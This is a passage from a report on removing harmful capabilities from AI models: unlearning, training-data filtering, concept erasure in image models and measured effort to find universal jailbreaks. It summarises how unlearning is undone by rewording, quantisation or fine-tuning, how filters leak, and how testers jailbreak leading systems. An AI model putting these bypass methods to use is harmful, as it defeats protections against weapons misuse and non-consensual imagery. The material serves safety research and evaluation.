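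Prompts alone can still defeat weak unlearning. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) found that simple rewording or five examples in the prompt could raise accuracy on unlearning tests more than tenfold. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (Yan, Liu and Jiang, 2025) found that jailbreaks still got harmful biological content from a Llama-2 model that had unlearned it with NPO. But the better methods have held up against prompts in some tests, including the one in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* where only retraining brought the answers back.

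A company can also undo the unlearning by accident. Companies often round a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, and unlearning may change the weights by less than the rounding does. The rounded model can then be almost the same as the model before unlearning. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tests for this and also samples several random answers instead of taking only the most likely one. A provider should therefore test the rounded version that customers will use, and ask each question more than once.

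Unlearning may also reveal what the company wanted the model to forget. In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) identified all of the forgotten people or things and reconstructed up to 95% of the forgotten questions, using only prompts and knowledge of the retained data. This hardly matters for knowledge of bioweapons, since anyone could guess that a company had tried to remove it. It could be serious for a person who asked a company to delete their data and didn't want anyone to know.

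### When the company offers fine-tuning

A fine-tuning service lets customers upload examples, and the company trains a private copy of the model on them. Customers can then do the kind of retraining that defeats most unlearning, even if the weights never leave the company's servers. Deeb and Roger's 628 questions would be a small upload for such a service.

Checking uploads for forbidden material should help. *Distance Is Not Enough* found that attacks using forgotten examples recovered far more than attacks using indirect substitutes. But a check on the topic would miss the questions Yoon and colleagues asked about other authors, whose form brought back the forgotten names. Doshi and Stickland found that training on unrelated data could restore almost all of the original performance. A customer could therefore restore a model's dangerous knowledge without meaning to.

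A safer approach is to check the data before training and test each customised model afterwards. *The WMDP Benchmark* suggests that a company could also apply unlearning again after a customer's fine-tuning. This would add to the cost of every job and might weaken what the customer had paid to teach the model. If the customised model still fails the test, the company can withhold it or run it only behind stricter filters.

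## Leaving the material out of training

Unlearning and concept erasure both start from a model that already has the unwanted capability. A developer can instead filter out the material that would teach it before training begins. If the filter misses nothing important, the result is a model that never had the capability, which is the standard for judging removal.

### How a training filter works

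The text used to train a language model can run to hundreds of millions of documents, so developers filter it in stages, starting with the check that needs the least computation. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage filter for text related to biological weapons. First, a language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the training documents contained fewer than two of those terms and passed without further checks. A small classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents then scored the rest, and the filter removed those that scored above a threshold. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model did.

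Like an output classifier, a training filter can make two kinds of mistake. One is to throw away useful material, such as an article on kitchen hygiene that mentions pathogens. In the last phase of training, the filter's word list flagged 9.36% of the documents, and its classifier cleared nearly half of those, leaving 4.96% to remove. A developer who used only the list would have lost a lot of harmless science.

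The filter can also miss material, and a model may learn the capability from the little that remains. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that was trained on English documents but picked up basic French from short snippets in some of them. A training filter's mistake can affect everything the model does afterwards and takes more training to correct, whereas an output classifier's mistake affects one answer.

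### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens of text. They left the text unfiltered for one model and, for the others, chose to remove too much rather than too little. For the most strictly filtered model, they used the word list alone and removed every document it flagged, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in the last. For another model, they used the same filter in the main phase and the gentler two-stage filter in the last.

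They tested the models on the biology questions from WMDP. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on these questions, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In a second test, of 1,076 questions, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the other options.

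On the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the first, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, as intended, but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on forbidden text. Filtering did no apparent damage to general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension outside biology. However, O'Brien and colleagues had trained the unfiltered model only until it scored about 50% on the original WMDP questions, so filtering had less knowledge to keep out than it would in a leading model.

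Filtering worked best against attempts to teach the models the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on biological weapons-related papers for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than in any earlier study they compared with their own. The models showed substantial resistance throughout, outperforming existing post-training methods by more than a factor of ten, according to O'Brien and colleagues. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't improve the filtered models' scores. A customer who fine-tunes a filtered model for an innocent purpose is therefore unlikely to restore the knowledge by accident, although this can happen after unlearning.

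The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which is very little computing compared with what it takes to train the model. The attacker also needed a large collection of specialist papers, which for some subjects may be harder to get than the computing time.

Filtering did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. A model connected to a search tool could get the same help, although anyone with that tool could also look up the information directly. Circuit breaking stopped the models from using the abstracts, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

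O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the filtered models false information about biological weapons, but this didn't work. Training on the false documents often raised the models' scores, perhaps because text that merely sounded like biology helped them guess the answers.

### Filtering single words

A document filter has to keep or drop a whole document, even if only one paragraph is a problem. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while keeping biology, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights.

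In the milder version, the model still reads the medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them:

loss = −Σ mₜ × log P(token t | earlier tokens)

where mₜ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. In the stricter version, a blank marker also replaces each medical token, so the model never reads it. To find the tokens, Rathi and Radford trained a small classifier that takes account of the words on both sides, because "virus" could belong to medicine or to computer security.

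They measured the effect as

compute slowdown = computation spent on the filtered model ÷ computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with the stricter token filter. An unfiltered model could therefore have matched the token-filtered model's medical ability with less than a seven-thousandth of the training. The slowdown grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers of larger models. On two sets of medical exam questions, the token-filtered models scored about as well as guessing, and one wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Their biology scores fell slightly, and their scores in other subjects were unaffected.

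Rathi and Radford found that a model trained with the stricter token filter was easier to teach to refuse medical questions than an unfiltered one, although its lack of medical knowledge might be expected to make those questions harder to recognise. After refusal training, it refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The document-filtered model did much worse and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

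The 7,000 figure measures how far behind the filtered model is before anyone attacks it, not how hard it is to restore the capability. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-weight models on medical papers, undoing the stricter token filter took 13 times as much text as undoing RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activity on a subject. Undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much text as undoing RMU. Document filtering had a much larger advantage in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies used different subjects, tests and unlearning methods.

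Token filtering depends heavily on the classifier's accuracy. When Rathi and Radford added errors to the classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, but this makes the model somewhat worse at everything. Rathi and Radford also warn that a large enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. They have not tested this, and the models in their study are tiny by 2026 standards.

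### Pushing against a subject during training

Filtering out a subject doesn't train the model to avoid it, so the model may still infer some of it from the remaining text. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used some of the removed documents to train the model against the subject while it was learning everything else.

They again used medicine as the stand-in, and trained models with 113 million to about 1 billion weights. A classifier ranked the documents by medical content, and the filter removed the highest-ranked ones, which made up 20% of the text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the program took one step of gradient ascent on the documents with the most medical content, making the model worse at predicting them. Gradient ascent tends to severely damage a finished model, but here the ordinary training between ascent steps could repair much of the damage to the model's performance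 on other subjects.

To test each model, Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned it on papers from PubMed, a database of medical research, until it predicted new PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model did. At every model size, this took more than twice as many PubMed tokens with DETER as with filtering alone or with filtering followed by RMU. The table gives the token counts in millions.

| Size of model (weights) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
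|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, restoring the capability took about 20 times as much fine-tuning after DETER as after filtering alone, and 14 times as much as after RMU. If the filtered model counts as one that never learned medicine, DETER's restoration ratio is about 20, so restoring the capability takes more fine-tuning than teaching it to a model that never had it. No other method described so far has achieved this.

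But the 2.09 million tokens are only 0.01% of what the model originally trained on, and filtering alone was overcome with a twentieth as many tokens. The target was probably also fairly easy to reach, since some of the improvement could come from getting used to the style of medical papers rather than from learning medicine. Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned their two largest models for longer, up to about 0.08% of the original training, and also tested them on medical questions. At the end, DETER still had an advantage over document filtering, but token filtering had caught up with DETER.

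One of their side experiments shows why a low score on the forbidden subject proves little. Training programs use running averages to smooth each change to the weights. When ordinary training and the gradient ascent shared these averages, the smallest model became much worse at medical text than when each had its own. Nearly all of the extra loss in performance disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning, and the model was no harder to restore.

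### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, has tried filtering on a far larger commercial model. On 23 October 2026 it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has roughly 3 trillion weights, and said it would publish them by 4 November. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), the company removed cybersecurity-related data from the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks but kept general coding.

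Moonshot then ran its own hacking test on the released model and on a version trained without the cuts. For each task, the model had three attempts to write a working attack on a recently disclosed flaw in real software, such as the Linux kernel (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81.0%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

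Filtering the training data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the filtered version still scored 47.7 percentage points above K3, which is about five sixths of the 57.2-point gain from training on the unfiltered data.

The filter probably came too late to have a larger effect. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training on top. Maier reports that the filter applied to that later training, so it couldn't undo anything K3 had already learned about security. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered the data from the first step of training.

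Hacking is also harder to separate from related skills than facts about viruses are. Someone who can read a large program, find the mistake in it and write code that runs correctly already has most of what an attack requires, and Moonshot deliberately kept those skills. Maier says nobody deliberately trained the model to hack, and that the ability grew along with the rest of its training. A model that can combine permitted skills may not need many examples of hacking.

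The design of the test may have helped the model too. For each task, Moonshot gave it the program's source code and a short hint, which, like the abstracts in *Deep Ignorance*, supplied some of the information the filter was meant to withhold. The filter may also have missed some material, but Moonshot's published results aren't enough to separate these explanations.

The company said it only wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would extend what the most capable hacking models can do, and it reported that a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test. By that standard the cuts succeeded, because an attacker could already download a slightly better model, but they did not make the company's model bad at hacking. A relearning test would show how much training it takes to recover the missing 9.5 points, and anyone with enough computing power can run one once the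 weights are published.

### Filtering pictures

The best-known attempt to filter nudity out of an image model's training data went wrong. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, from scratch on a filtered set of pictures from the web. A classifier estimated the probability that each picture was unsafe, and according to the model's documentation, the company set the threshold at 0.1. The filter would therefore have removed a picture with an estimated 85% chance of being harmless.

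Users soon complained that the new model was worse at drawing people, and at imitating celebrities and particular artists. Some of this was because Stability AI had also replaced the text encoder, and the new one had learned less about many artists' names. But when the company released version 2.1 two weeks later, it acknowledged that the filter had dramatically reduced the number of people in the training data. A nudity classifier can give slightly raised scores to images of swimwear and sport, and even to ordinary portraits.

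For version 2.1, Stability AI raised the threshold to 0.98 and trained version 2.0 further on the larger set of pictures. It said that the filter still removed adult content but had fewer false positives. Such a high threshold must have let some explicit pictures back in. The company had found that it couldn't use that classifier to exclude nearly all nudity without also excluding many pictures of people.

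Even with the strict filter, version 2.0 still produced nudity. When the concept-erasure method ESD was tested by its developers in 2023, version 2.0 produced more nudity than version 1.4 did after ESD had erased the concept. Filtering can also unbalance the training data. OpenAI found in 2022 that filtering out sexual images for its image generator DALL·E 2 removed a larger share of the pictures of women than of men. The company had to give the remaining pictures different weights in training to correct this.

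Developers of newer image models, including OpenAI, still filter their training data. Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX models, says in the documentation for its 2025 photo editor FLUX.1 Kontext that it filtered out several categories of sexual and other unsuitable material to prevent unlawful output from both text prompts and uploaded images. It also trained the finished model against certain uses, so it evidently didn't consider filtering sufficient. Alibaba's 2025 technical report on Qwen-Image lists a filter for unsuitable pictures among the first steps in preparing its data. The Qwen-Image family includes the open-weight editor that refused no requests in Yang and colleagues' tests.

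These descriptions reveal little about how well the filters work. A useful account would give the share of pictures removed, an estimate of what the filter missed, and the amount of retraining needed to restore the model's ability to generate nudity. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar complaint about language model developers, who mention filtering without explaining what they removed or how they checked the result.

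The finding about information in the prompt may also matter for image editors, because a user could attach a reference picture that shows what the filtered model never learned to draw. How much this would help depends on the model, and none of the studies above tested it.

### Why filtering can't repair a model already in use

Filtering training data changes what a model learns, so it has no effect on a model that is already trained. Further training on clean data doesn't reliably help either. Marosi and Antal's chess models kept most of the benefit of their earlier training on a skill even after they seemed to have lost the skill.

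The developer therefore has to train a replacement, which for a large model takes far longer than the six days in which X announced its restrictions on Grok. It also has to know before training starts what to leave out. A company that didn't foresee nudification when it collected its training images can filter them for its next model, but needs another way to block nudification in the current one.

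To make filtering less wasteful, Rathi and Radford suggest that a company that hosts its own models train the filtered model first, then teach a copy the missing subject and offer that copy only to trusted users, such as medical researchers. They found that teaching the copy would take the developer fairly little compute. A company with a separate paid service for adult images could use the same arrangement to keep nudity out of the model that edits photographs for everyone else.

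A company that hosts its model can switch every product to a replacement and retire the old version. A developer of open-weight models has to rely on people choosing the new one. Stable Diffusion 2.0 gave people a reason to keep using earlier versions, and researchers were still running most of their concept-erasure experiments on version 1.4 when it was four years old.

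## Whether the cut can be narrow

When Stability AI filtered nudity out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, the model also got worse at drawing people. There is an argument that any attempt to cut undressing out of an image model will either do damage of this kind or fail:

1. Undressing someone in a photograph combines abilities that are each lawful and wanted, namely drawing bodies, changing clothes and preserving a likeness.
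2. Models can combine abilities that they learned separately.
3. A change to the weights acts on abilities. It can't act on the purpose of a request, or on whether the person in the photograph agreed to it.

If all three premises hold, an edit to the weights either leaves every ingredient in place, so the model can still combine them, or damages an ingredient and some lawful uses along with it.

### Does a clothing editor need to draw nudity?

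Two of the three ingredients are hard to give up, because online shops want to show customers in different clothes and almost every portrait edit has to keep the face recognisable. The ability to draw bodies is easier to give up, at least in part. A model can put a coat or a swimsuit on someone without being able to draw realistic genitals, which most photo editors have little need for. A company willing to lose nude art and some medical illustration can therefore reject the first premise.

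This is a good reply for full nudity, but a lot of the harm comes from images that don't show it. Many of the images that Grok posted around New Year 2026 showed people in bikinis or underwear. A model that had never been trained to draw genitals could have made those, and a swimwear shop needs the same ability. Such a model could also already draw most of the shape of a body, so someone with the weights would probably need fairly little training to add the rest.

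### Combinations a model has never seen

In the clearest experiment on the second premise, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, 2023) trained diffusion models on circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small. Four of the eight possible combinations are enough to show a model what each property means. The models learned to draw combinations missing from their training, starting with those that differed from a training example in only one property.

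Each picture's score was the product of three probabilities: that its shape, its colour and its size were right. If a model gets each property right half the time, its score is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 13%. At 90% each, the score is 73%. The ability to combine properties can therefore seem to appear suddenly even though each part improves gradually. The multiplication comes partly from how the researchers scored the pictures, but it would apply to any task that needs every part to work.

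This multiplication also helps a developer who wants to block a combination of abilities. If two abilities stay at 90% and the third falls to 10%, the product is about 8%. Damaging one ability is enough, so the choice of which one to damage matters a great deal.

Okawa and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to large models, and real models are less reliable. In their examples, Stable Diffusion 2.1 could draw lizards and goldfish in unfamiliar colours, but when asked for an oddly coloured panda, it changed the background or lighting instead. Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025), in *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, found that models learn the rules for small parts of a picture first and need more data for the larger structure. A model trained on a moderate amount of data can produce a picture whose details fit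 together locally but which makes no sense as a whole.

Variety in the training data seems to help models generalize more than volume does. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) trained models on four shapes and eight colours, and found that adding more of the 32 combinations helped more than adding pictures of the same ones. Web-scale training data is extremely varied, so deleting one combination from it may change little. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) reports evidence from handwritten digits and photographs of faces that trained models already encode combinations absent from their training data. It tested only new combinations of familiar elements, so its results don't extend to elements that are themselves new to the model.

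The second premise is therefore well supported, though not as a universal rule. For undressing, the argument may not need the premise to hold in full. If a model was trained on unfiltered pictures from the web, those pictures probably included many nude people with visible faces, so only the particular person is new.

### Keeping children and sexual content apart

Child-safety organisations already give advice based on this premise. *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), from Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, warns that a model can combine adult sexual content with innocent pictures of children, so removing abuse images from the training data isn't enough. It asks developers of open-source models to do their best to keep pictures of children out of any dataset that contains adult sexual content, and cites Okawa and colleagues' experiment as evidence. Thorn's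 *Safety by Design One Year of Progress* still describes such combinations as a real risk and says more companies need to address it.

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested the approach with a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. They trained image models from scratch on datasets of 2.3 million and 34.3 million pictures, after removing as many pictures of children as they could. Their filter found 93.9% of the children in a sample from the smaller dataset, but it flagged 35% of the pictures without children. They estimate that about 9,800 pictures of children remained in the smaller dataset and 519,000 in the larger.

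With only ordinary prompts, 12 attempts on one filtered model and 9 on the other gave a 95% chance of at least one picture that people recognised as a child wearing glasses. Filtering did make the children look older, about 15 on average compared with 7 or 8 without it. Someone with the weights could undo most of the protection with 16 minutes of further training on one graphics processor.

Some of the leftover pictures may have shown children in glasses, so this wasn't a pure test of combination. Creţu and colleagues came closer in a second experiment, which used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model's training. No prompt they tried produced the character. They then trained the model further on 200 pictures of it, and 87 of the next 100 pictures they requested showed the character wearing glasses. The model had applied what it learned about glasses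 years earlier to a subject that was new to it.

Filtering out children had side effects too. One of the models became worse at drawing playgrounds, and it became harder to get pictures of young women from prompts for "woman" or "mother". An earlier model trained without any pictures of people couldn't draw people at all, which prevented harmful images of them but made the model much less useful.

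Thorn advises developers to keep images of children separate from adult sexual content in training data, and a model trained without one of the two can still be useful. This approach has no obvious equivalent for preventing nude images of adults, because every picture of adult nudity also shows an adult's body. The developer would have to leave nudity out of the training data altogether.

### Same picture, different consent

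The third premise is easiest to test with pairs of requests. In one pair, a woman about to have breast reconstruction uploads a photograph of herself so her surgeon can show her the likely result, and a former partner uploads the same photograph with the same instruction. In another, a lingerie company edits a picture of a model who has signed a release, and a stranger who found the picture online asks for the same edit.

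An image editor produces a picture according to

P(picture | photograph, instruction, weights)

In each pair, both users send the same photograph and instruction to a model with the same weights, so the output probabilities must also be the same. No change to the weights can separate the two requests, because the model receives nothing that distinguishes them.

The users could add that information to the request, but the former partner could also claim to have permission. A model might learn to use indirect signs of consent, such as studio lighting, but these would be wrong fairly often, and a stranger can copy a studio photograph as easily as a snapshot. Reliable evidence has to come from outside the picture, such as a clinic's verified account or a check that the user is the person shown.

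So the third premise holds, and no edit to the weights can block exactly the requests to undress someone without their consent. This matters less if lawful requests to undress someone are rare. A company could reasonably decide that a general-purpose photo editor should undress nobody, and leave surgeons to use specialised software. That block would be slightly too broad, but many people would accept losing the lawful uses.

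### Erasing the combination

Another reply accepts that the ingredients are all useful and tries to erase only their combination. Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, wanted a model that could draw children and wine but not children drinking wine. A language model first lists other combinations with the same theme, such as boys drinking beer. The image model then trains to reduce

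loss = α × e^(−D(combination)) + (1 − α) × e^(D(part 1) + D(part 2) + …)

where D is how far the edited model's noise estimates have moved from the original's for a given prompt, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term shrinks as the model changes its response to the combination. The second grows if its response to any single part changes. The method counts only the early denoising steps, which settle the broad contents of a picture.

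In one test, Nie and colleagues erased 100 pairings of an object with a painting style, such as a cat in a sketch. They continued each edit until a request for the pairing produced neither the object nor the style. Then they asked for the same object in other styles, and for other objects in the same style. Before the edits, a classifier recognised each 98.8% of the time.

| Method | Same object, other styles: object recognised | Other objects, same style: style recognised |
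|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues' method | 93.7% | 92.2% |
| SalUn | 91.6% | 42.8% |
| UCE | 87.3% | 73.1% |
| CA | 80.9% | 71.8% |
| FMN | 69.4% | 89.7% |
| ESD | 47.5% | 41.1% |

Most of the older methods block a combination largely by damaging one of its parts. SalUn, for instance, mostly damages the style, and FMN the object. Nie and colleagues' method blocks the combination while preserving both parts fairly well, so the argument's assumption that an edit must spoil one part to block the combination is wrong.

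A developer could try to block the combination of nudity and a real person's likeness in the same way, while still allowing nudes of invented people and clothed edits of real people. xAI needed roughly this kind of block to keep its adult feature. But Nie and colleagues' method identifies a combination by its words, whereas in an undressing request the person comes from a photograph. They also tested the method only with ordinary prompts, not with attempts to break the block. *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (2026) describes a newer method that needs no training, but it also corrects the text side of the model.

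*Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff et al., 2026) lists selectively blocking dangerous combinations among 15 open problems. It also notes that hardly anyone has studied how to stop a user from training two separate concepts back into a model together. Even a perfect solution would treat the surgeon and the former partner alike.

### What goes missing next to the target

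An edit with a single, well-defined target still tends to damage similar concepts. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested six erasure methods with 5,056 prompts about everyday objects in various sizes, colours and materials. According to one classifier, the model drew the concepts it was supposed to keep in 92% of cases before erasure and in 53% to 67% afterwards. The drop was largest for the concepts closest to the target. With every method, erasing "blue couch" also left the model unable to draw a blue chair.

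The same edits were often too narrow as well. Models that no longer drew a bird when asked for "a bird" still drew one when asked for "a red bird". With "vehicle" erased, prompts for particular kinds of vehicle still produced a vehicle 92% to 95% of the time, almost as often as before. Properties also moved to the wrong object. With "bench" erased, a request for a wooden bench and a bird could produce a wooden bird. Such errors rose from 35% of pictures to between 52% and 61%.

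Saha and colleagues left people out of their tests, but Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) compared 16 methods for erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Erasure or Erosion?*. They took 200 prompts that tended to produce nudity and wrote a harmless version of each, changing "a naked man" to "a man", for example. They also measured how well each model combined colours, shapes, positions and numbers of objects in unrelated pictures. The table shows some of the methods, with changes relative to the original model, which had a picture-quality score (FID, where lower is better) of 17.9.

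| Method | Nudity prompts blocked | Change on harmless twins | Change in combining objects and properties | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 93.5% | −1.8% | +1.2% | 18.2 |
| ACE | 99.5% | −14.7% | 0.0% | 18.3 |
| ESD | 93.0% | −9.2% | −10.5% | 18.0 |
| MACE | 89.5% | −36.6% | −16.6% | 18.8 |
| ADV | 100% | −64.5% | −36.6% | 18.5 |
| SalUn | 100% | −74.4% | −48.2% | 23.0 |
| EraseDiff | 100% | −92.7% | −83.7% | 73.1 |

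Komaei Koma and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off between erasing nudity and keeping other abilities, but their own results are more encouraging. ACE blocked nearly every prompt with no average loss in the model's ability to combine things, and UCE did almost as well with very little damage of any kind. However, these were ordinary prompts, and UCE did badly against the attacks in Lu and colleagues' tests.

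ACE did well on unrelated scenes but worse on the harmless twins, many of which are pictures of clothed people, the kind a clothing editor depends on. ADV's FID score barely moved, so a developer who checked only FID would have missed most of the damage. ADV's loss was 10.2% on a second test of combining objects, compared with 36.6% on the first, so estimates of side effects depend heavily on what the tester measures.

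### Is it the concept or the tool?

Some of this damage comes from crude editing. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests changes to the weights through which the prompt influences the picture. These weights are stored in tables, and each column of numbers has a length and a direction. When the researchers halved all the lengths, the model still drew cats normally. When they turned all the columns together by a small angle, the cat changed into something else but the picture stayed good. Turning each column separately ruined the picture.

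Better tools can make an edit narrower. Most quick edits replace a table W with W + Δ, which changes the columns' lengths, their directions and the angles between them. Sun and colleagues instead use P × W, where P is a rotation, so the lengths and angles stay the same. In their tests, this method erased up to 100 concepts in 4.3 seconds and preserved other concepts better than earlier methods did.

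Fu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, argue that there is also a limit that no tool can beat. They define the entanglement of a concept c as

E(c) = I(C; X)

where X is a picture made from a prompt that doesn't mention the concept, C records whether the concept is present, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Dogs turn up in many pictures of parks and families that nobody described as dog pictures, so "dog" is highly entangled. A little-known painting style is not. Their theorem is

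damage to other pictures ≥ f(E(c))

where f is some function that rises with entanglement.

The idea is plausible, but the theorem gives it less support than it seems to. The theorem assumes that the model has limited capacity, so that erasing a concept has to disturb weights that other prompts use. It also belongs to a framework with a perfect discriminator, a network that detects any remaining trace of the concept. The proof is only a sketch. Fu and colleagues also don't specify f, so the unavoidable damage could be tiny. The definition of entanglement makes sense only if C refers to the picture, but earlier in the paper C records whether the *prompt* contains the concept. If X comes only from prompts without the concept, that C never varies and the entanglement of every concept is zero.

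They also prove that a fully erased concept can't return as part of a combination if the combined concepts are independent. That might cover a dog in the style of Van Gogh, but it doesn't cover undressing, which depends on how bodies, clothes and poses relate to one another.

### Which targets come away cleanly

A target is easier to separate if few other abilities rely on it, if only a small number of words or inputs lead to it, and if the output alone shows that the model has broken the rule. A cut is also more useful if users can't easily supply the missing part themselves. By these standards, five common targets fall roughly into this order, easiest first. The order is a judgement from the evidence so far, since no study has compared all five.

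| Target | What else relies on it | Can a user supply what is missing? | Does the output show that it is forbidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One celebrity's face | Almost nothing | Yes, with a photograph | Usually |
| One artist's style | A few similar styles | Partly, with sample pictures | Usually |
| Dangerous chemistry | Some ordinary chemistry | Partly, with documents | Often, to an expert |
| Nudity | Pictures of people, medicine, art | Partly, with reference pictures | Yes |
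| Undressing a given person | Most edits of people and clothes | The photograph supplies the person | No, it depends on consent |

A celebrity's face is the easiest capability to remove narrowly because it is a specific set of facts attached to one name. In an image editor, however, erasing it achieves little because the user can supply the face again by uploading a photograph. A style is harder to define, but Gandikota and colleagues erased the styles of 100 artists at once with only a slight loss of general picture quality.

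A narrow cut is harder to judge for dangerous chemistry, because the best evidence comes from biology. There, filtering the training data did no apparent damage to other subjects, but unlearning with UNDO did some. Chemistry has one advantage over pictures, since an edit may need to remove only a few essential steps, leaving most of the surrounding science alone.

Nudity is easy to recognise but hard to remove on its own, because it overlaps with every other picture of a body and many different words can produce it. Preventing the undressing of a given person involves the same difficulties and also depends on consent. A developer can make the task easier by choosing a broader target, such as "no realistic nudity in any edit of an uploaded photograph" instead of "no undressing without consent". The broader rule would also refuse the surgeon's patient, but a classifier can check it from the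 finished picture, and a company can test an edited model against it without knowing who consented.

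## How much difficulty a block adds, and when that is enough

A company that can't cleanly remove its image model's ability to undress people has to rely on a block that some users will get past. The block can still prevent a lot of harm if getting past it takes long enough. The best measurements of that time come from text models and mostly concern biological weapons and cyberattacks.

### How long experts need

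The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests AI companies' safeguards by attacking them, with the companies' cooperation. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of this testing. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many different forbidden requests, for every system they tested. The jailbroken systems answered forbidden requests about as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

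An expert needed 10 minutes to get answers about biological misuse from one leading system. Another system, released six months later, took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long. The expert used a publicly known weakness in the first system but had to develop a new attack for the second. The institute attributes the longer time to extra layers of protection, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and to more work on finding and fixing jailbreaks. It doesn't name the two systems, which may come from different companies, and two results can't establish a trend.

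According to The Decoder, in 2026 the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including tasks with many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute couldn't check the final version because of a configuration problem.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures difficulty in money instead of time. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, wrote software that combines known jailbreak techniques into new ones and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

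OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports attacks by four private security organisations. Unlike ordinary users, the organisations received feedback on which layer of the safeguards had blocked each attempt.

| System | Tester | Domain | Effort to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed leading system | UK AI Security Institute | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Unnamed leading system, six months newer | UK AI Security Institute | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
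| GPT-5.5 | UK AI Security Institute | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |
| Grok 4.5 | FAR.AI | Chemical, biological and cyber | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | FAR.AI | Chemical, biological and cyber | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | FAR.AI | Chemical, biological and cyber | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Four private organisations | Cyberattacks, among others | None found that met OpenAI's criteria |

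The last two rows don't show that the newest models are unbreakable. OpenAI's own automated searches found further jailbreaks for GPT-6 Astra, which the company then worked to block. Those searches had access to the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, and one part of the effort used the equivalent of about 23 years on a single graphics processor. OpenAI also thinks universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates them even for the best-defended systems.

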